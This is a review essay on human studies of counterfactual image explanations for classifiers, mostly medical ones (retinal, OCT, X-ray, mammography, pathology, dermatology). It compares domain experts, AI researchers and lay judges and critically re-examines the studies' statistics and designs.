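Papers on edited images use the word "expert" for people with different kinds of knowledge. An ophthalmologist has domain expertise in retinal photographs. A researcher who trains classifiers on those photographs has AI expertise, and may have looked at thousands of retinas without ever examining a patient. A person with no training in medicine or machine learning can still become familiar with the task, and after 80 trials knows what the questions look like and perhaps also the kinds of mistakes the generator makes.

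A person can also be expert in some parts of a domain and not in others. *I-CEE* (Rong, Qian and colleagues, 2023) estimates expertise separately for each visual feature. Its program finds the concepts that a classifier uses, such as colour and shape. A user then labels some images, and the program searches for a weight between 0 and 1 for each concept, so that the weighted classifier would give the same labels as the user. Someone who sorts blocks only by colour, putting red cylinders and red cubes in one class, would get a high weight for colour and a low one for shape. In another example, a simulated user labels photographs of auklets, a group of seabirds, but can't tell the crested auklet from the least auklet. A real person like this might count as a bird expert in most studies and still see no change of class when an edit turned one of these species into the other.

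These weights measure how closely a person reasons like the classifier, which suits Rong and colleagues' purpose of choosing examples that help people predict its decisions. They are less suitable for measuring knowledge. If a classifier recognises a tench by the angler's hands, a fish biologist who ignores the hands would get a low weight for that concept. For a study of edited images, testing each participant on unedited images whose correct labels are known would be safer.

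### What domain knowledge could change

Domain knowledge could affect the judgments in at least three ways. Most of what follows is hypothesis, because researchers have mainly compared how experts and non-experts judge realism.

An expert knows which small signs define a class. The mildest stage of diabetic retinopathy, for example, often shows only as microaneurysms, tiny red dots where the wall of a small vessel bulges. If a counterfactual edit adds a few of these dots to a photograph of a healthy eye, an ophthalmologist should notice them and recognize the target class, while a lay participant might see no change. The same knowledge could make the ophthalmologist rate the edited image as less close to the original, because the dots indicate disease.

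An expert also knows which variation is normal. Healthy retinas differ in colour and brightness, so an ophthalmologist might disregard a slightly paler background that a lay participant takes for a symptom. Ilanchezian and colleagues noticed that some blood vessels became straighter and less spotty when their algorithm changed an image of a diseased eye into a healthy one, possibly because it had learned how the disease changes vessels. A lay participant who was told that the disease consists of spots would call the straightened vessels an off-target change. An ophthalmologist might accept them as part of the healthy picture, or might object that they make the image look like a different eye.

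Finally, experts can recognize image features that cannot occur in reality. Anyone can see a smudge, but noticing that a layer of tissue has the wrong thickness takes some knowledge of anatomy. It is less clear how experts respond to such a fault. They might refuse to name a class, or ignore the fault and grade the lesions as usual.

*Towards Human Cognition Level-based Experiment Design for Counterfactual Explanations (XAI)* (2022) proposes classifying explanations by whether they satisfy domain experts, novices, both or neither. An explanation that satisfies both groups is "generalized", and one that satisfies only the expert is "specialized", since it probably requires knowledge that the novice lacks. One that satisfies only the novice is "invalid" and is revised because the expert rejected it. One that satisfies neither is "false", perhaps because the classifier is biased or the counterfactual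 is implausible.

The third category doesn't suit images meant to expose a classifier's faults. An expert's objection to such an image may point to a fault in the classifier, as with the beard in the "blond" example, and revising the image until the expert agrees would remove the evidence of that fault.

### Picking the edited retina out of three

The most direct comparison of domain experts with AI experts comes from the retinal project. Ilanchezian and colleagues used an odd-one-out task. Each trial showed two real photographs and one edited one, and participants had to pick the edited one. All three images belonged to the same class, so participants could not identify the edited one by the presence of disease. The images disappeared after at most 20 seconds. Because participants had to pick exactly one image per trial, guessing would be right a third of the time, and a general tendency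 to call images fake would not affect the score.

Six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers who regularly worked with eye data each completed 80 trials, which gave 800 answers. The edited image came from the diffusion method in half of the trials and was a "sparse" counterfactual in the other half, made by the older method that changes pixels without a generative model. Participants picked out 36.3% of the diffusion images (95% interval 31.7% to 41.1%), which is compatible with guessing. The ophthalmologists picked out 90.4% of the sparse images and the AI researchers 80.6%.

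To see what these rates mean, suppose that participants really detect the edited image in a share k of trials and guess in the rest. They will then be right in a share p = k + (1 − k)/3 of all trials, which gives

k = (p − 1/3) / (2/3)

| Edited images | Judges | Correct picks | Share detected, after allowing for guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | All ten | 36.3% | 4% |
| Sparse | Ophthalmologists | 90.4% | 86% |
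| Sparse | AI researchers | 80.6% | 71% |

If the true value were 41.1%, the upper end of the interval for diffusion images, participants would be detecting about 12% of these images. Ilanchezian and colleagues' word "indistinguishable" is therefore slightly too strong, but the diffusion images were much harder to detect than those from the older method.

The difference between the two groups of judges is harder to interpret. Ilanchezian and colleagues fitted a regression model to all 800 answers and found that an AI researcher's odds of being right were 0.66 times those of an ophthalmologist (95% interval 0.47 to 0.94, p = 0.0197). They quote this p-value for the gap on sparse images, but the model pools sparse and diffusion images. The published percentages give an odds ratio of about 0.44 for sparse images alone. The pooled figure is closer to 1, so the groups must have differed less on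 the diffusion images. The researchers report that all the ophthalmologists, whatever their experience, were near chance on those images and that the AI researchers did about as well.

The model also treats the answers as independent, although they come from only ten people. Another approach would be to give each person one score and compare the groups by rank. There are 210 ways to divide ten people into groups of six and four, so if every ophthalmologist had beaten every AI researcher, the two-sided p-value would be 2/210, or about 0.01. If the only exception were one ophthalmologist who scored just below the best AI researcher, it would be 0.019. A p-value of 0.0197 from this test would therefore require almost complete separation of the two groups.

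Even a reliable difference between the groups would not isolate the effect of domain knowledge. The AI researchers had less medical training than the ophthalmologists but probably knew more about the flaws of generated images, which should have helped them. Two of the four AI researchers and one ophthalmologist also co-wrote the paper. If the AI researchers benefited from knowing the methods, the gap understates how much medical knowledge helps. The study had no lay participants, so it is unknown how people with neither advantage would have done.

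The choice of real photographs affected what participants could notice. The classifier groups mild disease with healthy eyes, and of the 160 real photographs, 40 showed healthy eyes and 40 showed mild disease, so about half of the real images in the "healthy" trials apparently had a few lesions. A "healthy" edit with traces of old lesions would not stand out among them. Participants still found the healthy edits more easily than the diseased ones, with an odds ratio of 1.82 across both methods. Ilanchezian and colleagues suggest that the diffusion model smooths the picture when it removes lesions. In the diseased trials, half of the real photographs showed severe or proliferative disease, the two most advanced stages, which the algorithm rarely imitates well. Participants might have done well by always picking the mildest of the three images, but they evidently didn't use this strategy with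 much success.

### Where medical knowledge helped more

The same project repeated the task with optical coherence tomography (OCT), which shows the retina's layers in cross-section. Here the ophthalmologists could tell that something was wrong. Six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers again completed 80 trials each, this time only with diffusion images. Each person's trials included 20 for each of four classes: normal eyes, drusen (deposits that push up one of the layers), diabetic macular edema (a build-up of fluid) and choroidal neovascularization (abnormal vessels growing from below).

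The ophthalmologists did better than chance in every class. They were best at spotting images that the algorithm had changed from diseased to normal. They got 66.7% of these right, which is equivalent to detecting half of them and guessing the rest. The AI researchers did significantly worse overall, with an odds ratio of 0.44 (0.33 to 0.60). For example, if the ophthalmologists were right in 60% of trials, the AI researchers would be right in about 40%. This odds ratio has the same weakness as the one for photographs, but the effect is larger.

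Ilanchezian and colleagues' explanations fit the third hypothesis. When the algorithm made a badly diseased retina "normal", it filled the cavities with tissue of the right brightness but often left the retina at the wrong thickness, which ophthalmologists rely on when they decide whether a retina is healthy. The drusen that the algorithm added formed waves that were too regular, and participants reported afterwards that they had quickly learned to look for this. Anyone can learn this cue within a few trials, so familiarity with the task also played a part. The AI researchers were particularly weak on fluid and abnormal vessels, which Ilanchezian and colleagues attribute to their lack of experience with these diseases.

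Comparing the photographs with the OCT scans suggests that expertise matters most when an edit must change the structure of the whole image. Early diabetic retinopathy consists of small, local lesions, which an algorithm can add to a photograph without disturbing the rest. However, the two experiments were not designed to test this. They also involved different diseases, and most of the OCT scans came from advanced cases.

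### Grading without knowing which images are edited

Ilanchezian and colleagues ran a second study, with masked grading, to test whether the edits showed the target class. Five ophthalmologists with 3 to 14 years of experience saw 40 photographs one at a time, in mixed order, and judged whether each showed referable diabetic retinopathy, meaning disease serious enough to send the patient to a specialist. Twenty photographs were real and twenty were edited, and each set had ten healthy and ten diseased images. The correct answer for an edited image was its target class, so the task measures perceived class change indirectly.

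The ophthalmologists correctly classified 81% of the real images and 78% of the edited ones. Guessing would have given 50%, so the 78% is good evidence that most edits conveyed the target class to people who know the disease. The comparison with real images is much less certain. The odds ratio for edited versus real images was 0.83 (95% interval 0.41 to 1.65, p = 0.6), so if accuracy on real images is 81%, accuracy on edited ones could be anywhere from 64% to 88%. At 64%, it would be hard to defend the claim by Ilanchezian and colleagues that the edits "faithfully introduce meaningful features of each class".

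Establishing equivalence would require a far larger study. If the true accuracy is 80% for both kinds of image and a difference of up to 5 percentage points counts as negligible, a study would need about 1,100 independent answers for each kind to have an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence. This study had 100 answers for each kind, from five people.

The edited images had also passed two filters. First, the researchers kept an edit only if the classifier had labelled the original correctly and gave the target class a confidence above 0.5 after the edit, so ophthalmologists never graded an edit that had failed to change the decision. Second, more than five participants had failed to spot each of the 20 edited images in the odd-one-out task. This second filter was loose, because if ten people guess among three images, at least six will miss the edited one about 79% of the time. Most of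 the diffusion images would therefore have passed even if their realism had varied little. Still, the filter removed the least convincing ones, so the 78% doesn't describe the method's typical output.

Other choices worked against the edited images, which included no extreme cases of disease. Such cases are easy to grade, and three of the real images were severe or proliferative. The paper describes the real diseased photographs as mostly mild or moderate, but elsewhere counts only moderate or worse disease as referable. If the ten "diseased" images included mild cases, an ophthalmologist who correctly chose not to refer them would have lost points, and the 81% would be too low.

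One of the five graders was an author who had also taken part in the earlier tasks and may have remembered some of the images. The AI researchers did not grade, so the study can't show whether domain knowledge helps people recognise a class change. It probably does, though a researcher who has spent years with labelled retinal photographs might also do quite well.

### How the closeness setting affected flips

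Neither task measured proximity. Participants never saw an original beside its edited version, so they could not judge whether the eye was still the same or what else had changed. The only results on the trade-off between proximity and decision change are computed.

Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models*, an earlier version of the paper, give the formula that controls this trade-off. At every denoising step, the algorithm shifts the image in the direction

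λc · gc/‖gc‖ − λd · gd/‖gd‖

Here gc is the classifier's gradient for the target class, and gd is the direction in which the image moves away from the original fastest. Dividing each by its length leaves only the direction, so the weights λc and λd alone determine how strongly each affects the edit, whatever the image. The closeness setting is λd. The table shows how many edited images failed to change the classifier's decision, calculated from the published percentages.

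| Closeness setting λd | Healthy to diseased: no change of decision | Diseased to healthy: no change of decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3 of 73 (4.1%) | 27 of 100 |
| 0.5 | 1 of 73 (1.4%) | 14 of 100 |
| 0.3 | 0 of 73 | 6 of 100 |

(The text of the paper puts the failures at 0.7 in the second direction at "a third", but its table has 27.0%.)

Adding disease to an image is easy because a few small lesions are enough. Removing it requires erasing almost every lesion, which takes a larger change if the disease is advanced. This is consistent with Ilanchezian and colleagues' finding of traces of lesions at the higher settings, mostly in severely diseased eyes.

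The value of 0.5 was chosen by looking at the images, and the paper describes the choice between 0.3 and 0.5 as a matter of judgement. An ophthalmologist's opinion would be especially useful here, because "healthy" in this classifier means "not referable". The decision can therefore change while a few small lesions remain, as in mild disease. An ophthalmologist grading for referral would accept such an image but would say no if asked whether the eye is healthy. A lay participant might say yes without having noticed the lesions. A study that compares the two groups has to give everyone the classifier's definition of the class.

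### When "expert" means machine learning

The *CoCoX* study (Akula, Wang and Zhu, 2020) included both experts and non-experts, but the experts' field was machine learning. *CoCoX* explains a classifier's decision by identifying the features that one would have to add to an image or delete from it to change its predicted class. Akula, Wang and Zhu argue that such explanations are "more natural for both expert and non-expert users" and report that their method significantly outperforms others.

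Delaney and colleagues found serious problems with the evidence. It appears to come from two separate experiments, one with 20 machine-learning experts and one with 60 non-experts. Each experiment divided its participants among ten conditions, most of which used a different method of explanation, so each condition had two experts or six non-experts. Each participant saw five test images, so the result for CoCoX is based on ten answers from experts and 30 from non-experts. Delaney and colleagues think a design with ten conditions needs several hundred participants.

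Ten answers give only a rough estimate. If eight are favourable, the 95% interval for the true rate is about 49% to 94%, even ignoring that only two people gave the answers. There were also only five test images, and Delaney and colleagues note that these may have happened to suit CoCoX. They also question the training phase, in which participants apparently saw the classifier's decision for 15 images and had to name an alternative class for each, without feedback. This would be good practice for counterfactual explanations but of little use for the seven non-counterfactual methods.

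The experiments measured agreement with the classifier's predictions and satisfaction with the explanation. A person can agree with a prediction without looking closely at what would change it, so these results don't show how people judge proximity or class change. They also don't show the effect of domain expertise, since machine-learning experts are lay people when it comes to the content of most photographs. The positive results in both experiments at most weakly suggest that people don't need AI expertise to like this kind of explanation.

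### Evidence from heatmaps

Research on saliency maps is older and larger, but it has the same gap. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 studies of how such heatmaps affect people's performance in tasks with images. Her percentages correspond to these numbers of studies:

| Participants | Share of studies | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Lay people | 61.8% | 42 |
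| Not described, presumably lay people | 16.2% | 11 |
| People with a technical background, such as computer science students | 7.4% | 5 |
| Domain experts | 8.8% | 6 |
| AI experts | 5.9% | 4 |

Only one of the 68 studies examined the role of domain expertise. It compared how more and less expert radiologists looked for bone fractures with the help of different heatmaps. The more expert radiologists benefited more from fine-grained maps than from coarse ones. The less expert radiologists did better with an ordinary heatmap than with one that used red and blue to indicate whether a fracture was present. Müller suggests that experts may be better at working out what a problem is from seeing where it is.

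That idea suggests that counterfactual images could help lay participants more than experts, because the images show the altered feature itself as well as its location, and experts already know what to look for. But a lay participant who sees a new dot in a retina still has to know what the dot means. Müller's review can't settle whether lay participants benefit more, because it left out studies whose explanations consisted only of synthetic images.

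Müller found two studies of AI expertise, with different outcomes. In one, participants had to find faults in a classifier, and AI experts relied on heatmaps more than people with less experience did. In the other, participants classified everyday images, and AI experts gained no more from the heatmaps than lay people. AI expertise seems to help with questions about the classifier but not with questions about the picture. If the same is true of counterfactual images, AI experts should be better at predicting the classifier's output but no better at seeing the target class. Lay participants who read X-rays with the help of explanations are a separate case, which involves understanding both the model and the image.

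### Birders and machine-learning users

In *Interactivity x Explainability*, Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025) separated machine learning expertise from birding expertise by recruiting four groups of six people: high in both, high in machine learning only, high in birding only, and low in both. Participants rated themselves on a five-point scale for each subject. Those who had taken a course or had practical experience counted as high, while those who knew the basics and could hold a short conversation counted as low. A participant rated high in birding could therefore be a keen amateur rather than an ornithologist. All 24 participants had an academic or research affiliation.

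In video calls of 90 to 100 minutes, each participant tried 12 explanations of a bird classifier's decisions. Three of these let participants create counterfactuals. A photograph came with six menus, one per body part, and each menu offered the original feature and one alternative, such as a red wing or a blue one. This made 64 images possible. Choosing an alternative changed the photograph and, where relevant, the explanation and the predicted species. The researchers had mocked up everything in advance, so the study shows how people use such a tool, not how a real classifier behaves.

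Twelve of the 24 participants found the counterfactuals confusing and hard to interpret, particularly those with little knowledge of either subject. Apparently five of the six people in that group were confused, compared with seven of the other 18. With so few people, chance could easily produce a difference this large. If confusion were unrelated to expertise, a group of six would include at least five of the twelve confused participants about 8% of the time. Panigrahi and colleagues report no statistical comparison between the groups, and nobody had singled out this group in advance.

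In 61 of 72 trials, people usually used the menus to make one edit at a time, resetting it before trying the next. This is a controlled test that can distinguish the effect of a lesion from that of a texture, or the effect of a beard from that of hair colour. Eleven people struggled to separate the effects of the edits, which could interact, but 20 of the 24 found the counterfactuals useful for understanding the classifier's reasoning in general. These results suggest that studies of edited images should show one edit at a time to people who know neither the subject nor the technology, because an image with several changes may confuse them for reasons unrelated to its quality.

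Panigrahi and colleagues did not ask whether an edited bird was close to the original or whether it now looked like another species. Their four-group design would suit both questions because it separates the effect of knowing birds from that of knowing classifiers. The retinal study could not separate the effects of domain and classifier knowledge because its ophthalmologists and AI researchers differed in both.

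### Asking both groups both questions

None of these studies asked experts and lay people about both proximity and class change for the same images. Delaney and colleagues, whose review goes up to 2022, describe two other user studies of counterfactual explanations for images in some detail. One measured how accurately people could classify birds, and the other asked 1,150 people how well they understood a program that recognises drawings. Studies with only clinicians as judges also cannot show how expertise affects these judgments, because they have no lay group for comparison.

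The difficulty is partly one of numbers. Suppose that six ophthalmologists and 60 lay people judge the same edited photographs, and that individuals' rates of "yes" vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points in both groups. The standard error of the difference between the groups is then

√(10²/6 + 10²/60) ≈ 4.3 points

which gives a margin of error of about 8 points. Recruiting thousands of lay people would barely improve it, since the six ophthalmologists alone account for nearly all of the uncertainty. With 12 ophthalmologists, the margin would be about 6 points.

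The most important comparison is whether the gap between experts and lay people differs between the proximity and decision-change questions. Experts might say "yes" less often to both because they are stricter. But if they see the target class more often than lay people and judge the same images to be less close, strictness can't be the reason. A better explanation is that experts notice small signs of disease.

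An experiment could also test that explanation by teaching half of the lay participants what microaneurysms and other lesions look like before they judge the edited images. If a short lesson brought their answers about class close to those of the ophthalmologists, knowledge of the signs would account for most of the difference. The participants who took the lesson might still accept an OCT scan with the wrong thickness, because a lesson on lesions would not teach them what a whole retina should look like.

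## Studies with clinicians as judges

In *Explaining the black-box smoothly*, Singla, Eslami and colleagues (2023) showed 12 radiology residents edited chest X-rays. They asked whether the images still looked like the same patient and whether the changes were related to cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), the condition the classifier was meant to detect. The residents had finished medical school and at least a year of radiology training.

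The residents compared two ways of editing X-rays. The researchers' own method is a generative adversarial network that redraws an X-ray so that the classifier outputs roughly a chosen probability. Raising that probability step by step gives a video that moves gradually from a negative decision to a positive one. The other method, CycleGAN, is an older network that learns to convert one set of images into another. Singla and colleagues trained it on 2,000 X-rays that the classifier had labelled positive with high confidence and 2,000 that it had labelled negative. CycleGAN doesn't use the classifier while editing, and it changed the decision only about half the time. The residents saw its results as a loop of two images.

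Each resident worked through six X-rays. The classifier's prediction was clearly positive for two, borderline for two and clearly negative for two. For each X-ray, residents made their own diagnosis and then saw the classifier's decision without an explanation. They then saw a saliency map and the two kinds of video in random order. Residents rated their agreement with several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Each average in the table comes from 72 answers.

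| Statement | No explanation | Saliency map | CycleGAN | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I understand how the AI system made the above assessment for Cardiomegaly" | 3.14 | 3.31 | 3.24 | 3.72 |
| "The changes in the video are related to Cardiomegaly" | – | – | 2.83 | 3.46 |
| "Images in the video look like a chest X-ray" | – | – | 4.55 | 4.24 |
| "Images in the video look like the chest X-ray from a given subject" | – | – | 4.51 | 4.14 |

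The third statement measures realism, because a different patient's X-ray would also look like a chest X-ray, but Singla and colleagues describe it as a measure of proximity. The fourth statement is about identity. The phrase "a given subject" could mean any one person. The list of questions in a manuscript version, *Explaining the Black-box Smoothly* (2022), has "the subject", which is clearer.

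CycleGAN scored higher than the new method on realism and identity, but lower on relevance to the disease, because it changed the images very little. In 23 answers, residents wrote that they could not see the changes in the CycleGAN video, and one remarked that the two images differed no more than a repeat X-ray would. The new method scored 0.37 points lower on identity, but its average of 4.14 still means that residents generally recognised the patient.

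The second statement, like the ImageNet question about meaningful features, does not quite measure perceived class change, because a heart can grow and still look normal. The residents diagnosed every original X-ray but none of the edited ones. Asking the residents to diagnose the final frame would have measured this directly.

The only significant difference in the residents' understanding of the classifier was between the new method and no explanation (p = 0.018). The new method was not significantly better than a saliency map or CycleGAN. The order may also have helped, because the condition without an explanation always came first, and the residents had already spent time on the same X-ray when they reached the later ones. Some of the new method's advantage may come from its presentation, since it had a gradual video and apparently a heatmap, while CycleGAN had two alternating frames.

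For each X-ray, residents also chose the explanation that had helped them most. They chose the new method in 57% of answers according to the paper's text, but in 24% according to its results table. The 57% is almost certainly right. The table lists 5%, 18% and 16% for the other three conditions, and the average of those three and 57% is exactly 24%, so the overall average probably ended up in the new method's row. The reported test statistic, F = 21.5, also fits 57% better, because 57% would give an F of about 25 and 24% would give about 3.5.

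The analysis treats the 72 answers to each statement as independent, though they come from only 12 residents. For relevance to the disease, the difference of 0.63 has a t-value of 3.55. If each resident's six differences correlate at 0.3, the design effect is 2.5 and t falls to about 2.25, barely above the 5% significance threshold of 2.20 for 12 residents. The result for relevance would probably remain significant under a stricter analysis, but it is based on six X-rays and one disease.

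### Telling edited images from real ones

*Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* replaces a marked lesion with healthy-looking tissue. A radiologist with more than 35 years of experience rated 70 edited mammograms and 30 real healthy ones without knowing which were which. The first rating, from 1 to 5, measured how plausible the whole image was as a real mammogram. The second measured how healthy the tissue looked inside a marked box, which in the edited images was where the lesion had been.

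The real and edited images both often scored only 2 or 3 for realism, with the edited ones slightly lower. The radiologist complained of low contrast, unnatural-looking soft tissue and cropped breasts in the original data. Without the 30 real images for comparison, a score of 2 or 3 would have looked like a failure of the editing method. For the tissue in the box, both kinds of image mostly scored 3 or 4, and the real ones again scored somewhat higher.

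This comparison can't rule out a moderate difference. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between 70 edited and 30 real images has a margin of error of more than 0.4 points. That margin covers only how this radiologist might rate other mammograms, not how other radiologists might rate them. The researchers also shrank the images to about a third of their original height for editing, then enlarged them again. They don't say whether they did the same to the real mammograms. If they didn't, a slight loss of sharpness could have revealed which images were edited.

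Six other radiologists then rated 40 edited mammograms each from a set of 100, so every image received two or three ratings. Images of the densest breasts received the highest ratings, and edits involving small lesions were more convincing than those involving large ones. The set contained no real mammograms, so the scores have no baseline. Three images received 5 out of 5 from everyone who rated them, but the first radiologist's reaction to the real images suggests that many real mammograms would not receive perfect scores either.

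The researchers wanted extra training data, so they added 1,410 edited mammograms, all labelled healthy, to the training set. An edit that left part of a lesion behind would train the classifier to ignore such remnants, so the rating of the tissue in the box matters more here than the rating of the whole image. No classifier guides the edits, and the researchers did not test whether the edits changed a classifier's decision.

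Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with pathologists in *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*. Their method, MoPaDi, edits tiles, which are small square sections of a digitised microscope slide. Three board-certified pathologists and one trainee each classified 300 tiles, half of them edited, as real or synthetic. They judged the edited tiles to be real in 250 of 600 answers (41.7%). Žigutytė and colleagues conclude that experts often found the images realistic.

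The raters could tell edited tiles from real ones better than chance. On average they correctly identified 58.3% of the edited tiles, and each of the four did better on the real ones. This gives a sensitivity (d′) of at least 0.42, which means that if shown one tile of each kind, they would pick the edited one at least 62% of the time. However, the researchers made each edited tile from a real tile that was also in the test, so raters saw the same tissue twice and may have recognised it.

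Experts can also find an image implausible for reasons its makers did not consider. *MiMICRI* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2024) is a tool for explaining classifiers of heart scans. A user picks a part of the heart, such as the muscle around the left ventricle, and the tool replaces it with the same part from another patient's scan. Guo and colleagues expected the results to be plausible because every part came from a real patient. Two medical experts found the tool helpful for checking the classifier against known medical facts, but doubted that some of the combined hearts could exist. The parts of a heart depend on one another in shape and function, so a ventricle from one patient may not fit the muscle of another.

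### Naming what changed

Because realism scores don't show what an edit changed, Žigutytė and colleagues also gave pathologists a checklist of tissue features for each classification task. A rater saw four or five images in a row, from the original tile to the fully edited one, and ticked the features present in the first image and those present in the last. This measures the change in specific signs of disease without requiring raters to guess the classifier's output.

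To make the edits, MoPaDi converts a tile into a list of 512 numbers, z, and shifts it:

z′ = z + α · 512 · d

Here d is the direction that raises the classifier's score for the target class, and α sets the size of the step. A diffusion model then redraws the tile from z′ and from a noisy version of the original, which preserves details the shift does not affect. The images in a row are made with increasing values of α.

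The tasks were to tell normal colon lining from tumour, to detect microsatellite instability (a build-up of errors in short, repeated stretches of DNA) in bowel cancer, and to tell two types of lung cancer apart.

| Task | Transitions | Direction of edit | Features that became less common | Features that became more common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon | 30 | Tumour to normal | Abnormal or dark nuclei, disorganised growth, dead tissue | Mucus-producing goblet-like cells |
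| Bowel cancer | 52 | Unstable to not unstable | Mucin, solid sheets of cells | Well-organised glands |
| Lung cancer | 32 | Squamous to adenocarcinoma | Keratin, bridges between cells | Glands, mucin |

These changes are what a pathologist would expect, and edits in the opposite direction broadly reversed them. At one setting, 98.8% of the edited lung tiles changed the classifier's decision, but some tiles meant to show adenocarcinoma still had squamous features. Those tiles belong in the cell of the two-by-two table where the decision changes but the participant still sees the original class. Žigutytė and colleagues suggest that the classifier may rely more on other features.

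For breast cancer, two raters described the changes in their own words. Each direction had only eight examples, so the percentages in the paper represent very few cases. When the edit changed lobular cancer to ductal, both raters noted darker nuclei in five of the eight. In the other direction, tumour cells lay singly in all eight, and seven lacked glands.

The published checklist results count a feature as present if at least one rater ticked it, so wrong ticks are more common in the results than in any one rater's answers. If each rater wrongly ticks a feature in 10% of images, at least one of three raters will do so in 27% of images (1 − 0.9³), and at least one of four in 34%. These errors affect the original and the edited tile alike, so they would not by themselves create a change in the expected direction. But the raters saw the original on the left and the edited tile on the right,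 and anyone who worked out the purpose of the sequence could have looked harder for the expected features at each end.

A checklist also limits raters to the features it lists. Many of the bowel cancer edits changed the colour of the tissue, which Žigutytė and colleagues attribute to differences in staining between hospitals. Raters have little opportunity to report this colour change on a list of histological features.

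In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), DeGrave, Cai and colleagues gave their experts more freedom. They audited five classifiers, two of them from smartphone apps, that distinguish melanoma from harmless look-alikes. All five did poorly on a set of images none had trained on. To edit images, the researchers used an improved version of a method by Singla and colleagues, which they trained separately for each classifier on two collections of photographs.

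The method made two counterfactuals from every original, one that the classifier labelled benign and one that it labelled malignant, and the dermatologists compared them with each other. If the generator smooths the skin in every image it produces, both images will be equally smooth and the dermatologists will not count this as a change. In the checklist study, pathologists compared an edited tile with a real one, so they could have mistaken a change caused by the redrawing for one made to alter the classifier's label.

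Two dermatologists independently judged the pairs in random order, without knowing which image the classifier had labeled malignant. They were first asked "Which image appears most likely to represent a melanoma?" and then recorded every attribute in which the two images differed. The analysis covered thousands of images. The researchers had removed pairs in which the edit did not change the classifier's decision and pairs with obvious flaws, so the analysis describes what successful edits changed, not how often editing succeeds.

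Dermatologists use some of these differences in their own assessments, such as darker pigment in the lesion, more colours and an irregular network of pigment. Other differences were in the surrounding skin, including its texture, pinkness, hair and brown spots. The colour balance of the photograph also differed. A classifier that responds to colour balance could classify the same patient's lesion differently if it were photographed with another camera. This is a practical concern for the two apps, because their users take the photographs themselves.

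### Confidence in a prediction

Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays*, tested whether counterfactuals help clinicians know when to disbelieve a classifier. They chose 240 X-rays in which a classifier had detected one of six abnormalities, 40 for each. Half of the detections were false positives according to the dataset's labels.

Two radiologists, with 2 and 12 years of experience, saw every X-ray twice, once with three kinds of heatmap and once with a short looping video of the X-ray losing the features the classifier had used, and a heatmap of the changes. Each time they answered "How confident are you in the model's prediction?" on a scale from 1 to 5. A perfect explanation would lead to a 5 for every correct prediction and a 1 for every false positive.

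With the counterfactual, confidence in correct predictions was 0.15 points higher than with the heatmaps (p = 0.01). Confidence in false positives was 0.04 points higher (p = 0.57). The first difference is significant and the second is not, but this doesn't show that counterfactuals helped the radiologists separate correct predictions from false ones. For that, one has to compare the two gains. The standard deviations are 0.95 and 1.06, and the published p-values fit 240 answers for each kind of prediction. The difference between the gains is then

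0.15 − 0.04 = 0.11, with a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.95²/240 + 1.06²/240) ≈ 0.18

The true difference could therefore be anywhere from −0.07 to 0.29, even if the answers were independent. The radiologists may simply have become slightly more confident in everything.

Cohen and colleagues single out two of the six abnormalities as the most promising. For a mass in the lung, confidence rose by 0.25 for correct predictions and fell by 0.15 for false positives. This difference of 0.40 is based on 40 answers of each kind. With a standard deviation of about 1, its margin of error is about 0.44. It was also the best of six noisy results, so it probably overstates the true difference.

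The comments are more informative than the averages. In some X-rays, the classifier had mistaken a port, a device under the skin for giving drugs, for a mass. The video showed the port shrinking, which made the mistake obvious. One radiologist also suspected that the classifier was detecting pneumothorax, air around a collapsed lung, from the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it. Such a classifier would be most confident about patients already being treated and might miss the untreated ones who need the diagnosis.

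Cohen and colleagues say that recognising false positives remained difficult. Some of these may have been correct detections that radiologists were right to trust, because the study counted a detection as wrong whenever the dataset's label was negative, even if the label was mistaken.

### What two readers can show

The studies by DeGrave, Cohen and Guo and their colleagues each relied on two experts. Two people can establish that something is possible. If one radiologist sees a port shrink in the video, and the classifier stops detecting a mass, a second radiologist adds little, because anyone can look at the same video or remove the port from the image and run the classifier again. Similarly, two dermatologists are enough to suggest that brown spots on the surrounding skin affect a classifier.

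Two people are too few to establish how radiologists in general respond. The p-value of 0.01 treats the answers as a sample of those this pair could have given. Generalising to other radiologists would require calculating each person's average gain and basing a margin of error on how much the two averages differ. That margin would be 12.7 times half the difference, because variation among radiologists can barely be estimated from two people.

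If one radiologist gained 0.10 points and the other 0.20, their average would be the published 0.15. Although the two would agree closely, the 95% interval for radiologists in general would run from −0.49 to 0.79. Doubling the number of X-rays would not narrow this interval if the two radiologists' averages stayed the same. With eight radiologists whose gains varied by the same amount, the margin would be about 0.06. Adding a few radiologists would therefore have improved precision far more than adding hundreds of images.

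The two radiologists may also not be typical readers. One has the same initials as a co-author of the 2021 paper that introduced the counterfactual method. If they are the same person, this radiologist may understand the method's videos better, and trust them more, than a colleague who sees them for the first time.

### Whose reasons does the expert see?

There is a good case that only experts can judge medical counterfactuals, because a lay participant would not know that a bright object is a port, that keratin points to squamous cancer or that two parts of a heart don't belong together. Traynis (2023), in *Explaining counterfactual images*, argues that a classifier is easier to audit because physicians can identify medically meaningful features. In MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Roxana Daneshjou, a senior researcher on the dermatology audit,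 reports that people with the least medical knowledge are the most likely to be misled when an explainable AI system is wrong.

An expert who sees a familiar sign in an edited image may assume that the classifier uses it as a doctor would. Singla's residents made this kind of assumption before they had seen any explanation. In 23 of the 72 answers about the decision alone, they either said that they understood it because it was correct or supposed that the classifier reasoned as they did. One resident assumed that the classifier simply compared the heart's width with the chest's, though nothing on the screen supported this. When the same residents later saw a heart grow in a video, some of them may have taken it as confirmation of what they already believed.

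The radiologists in the confidence experiment said that counterfactuals made them more confident that the classifier was using the correct feature. Half of the predictions they saw were false positives, and their confidence was no lower on those, so it was a poor guide to the classifier's reasoning.

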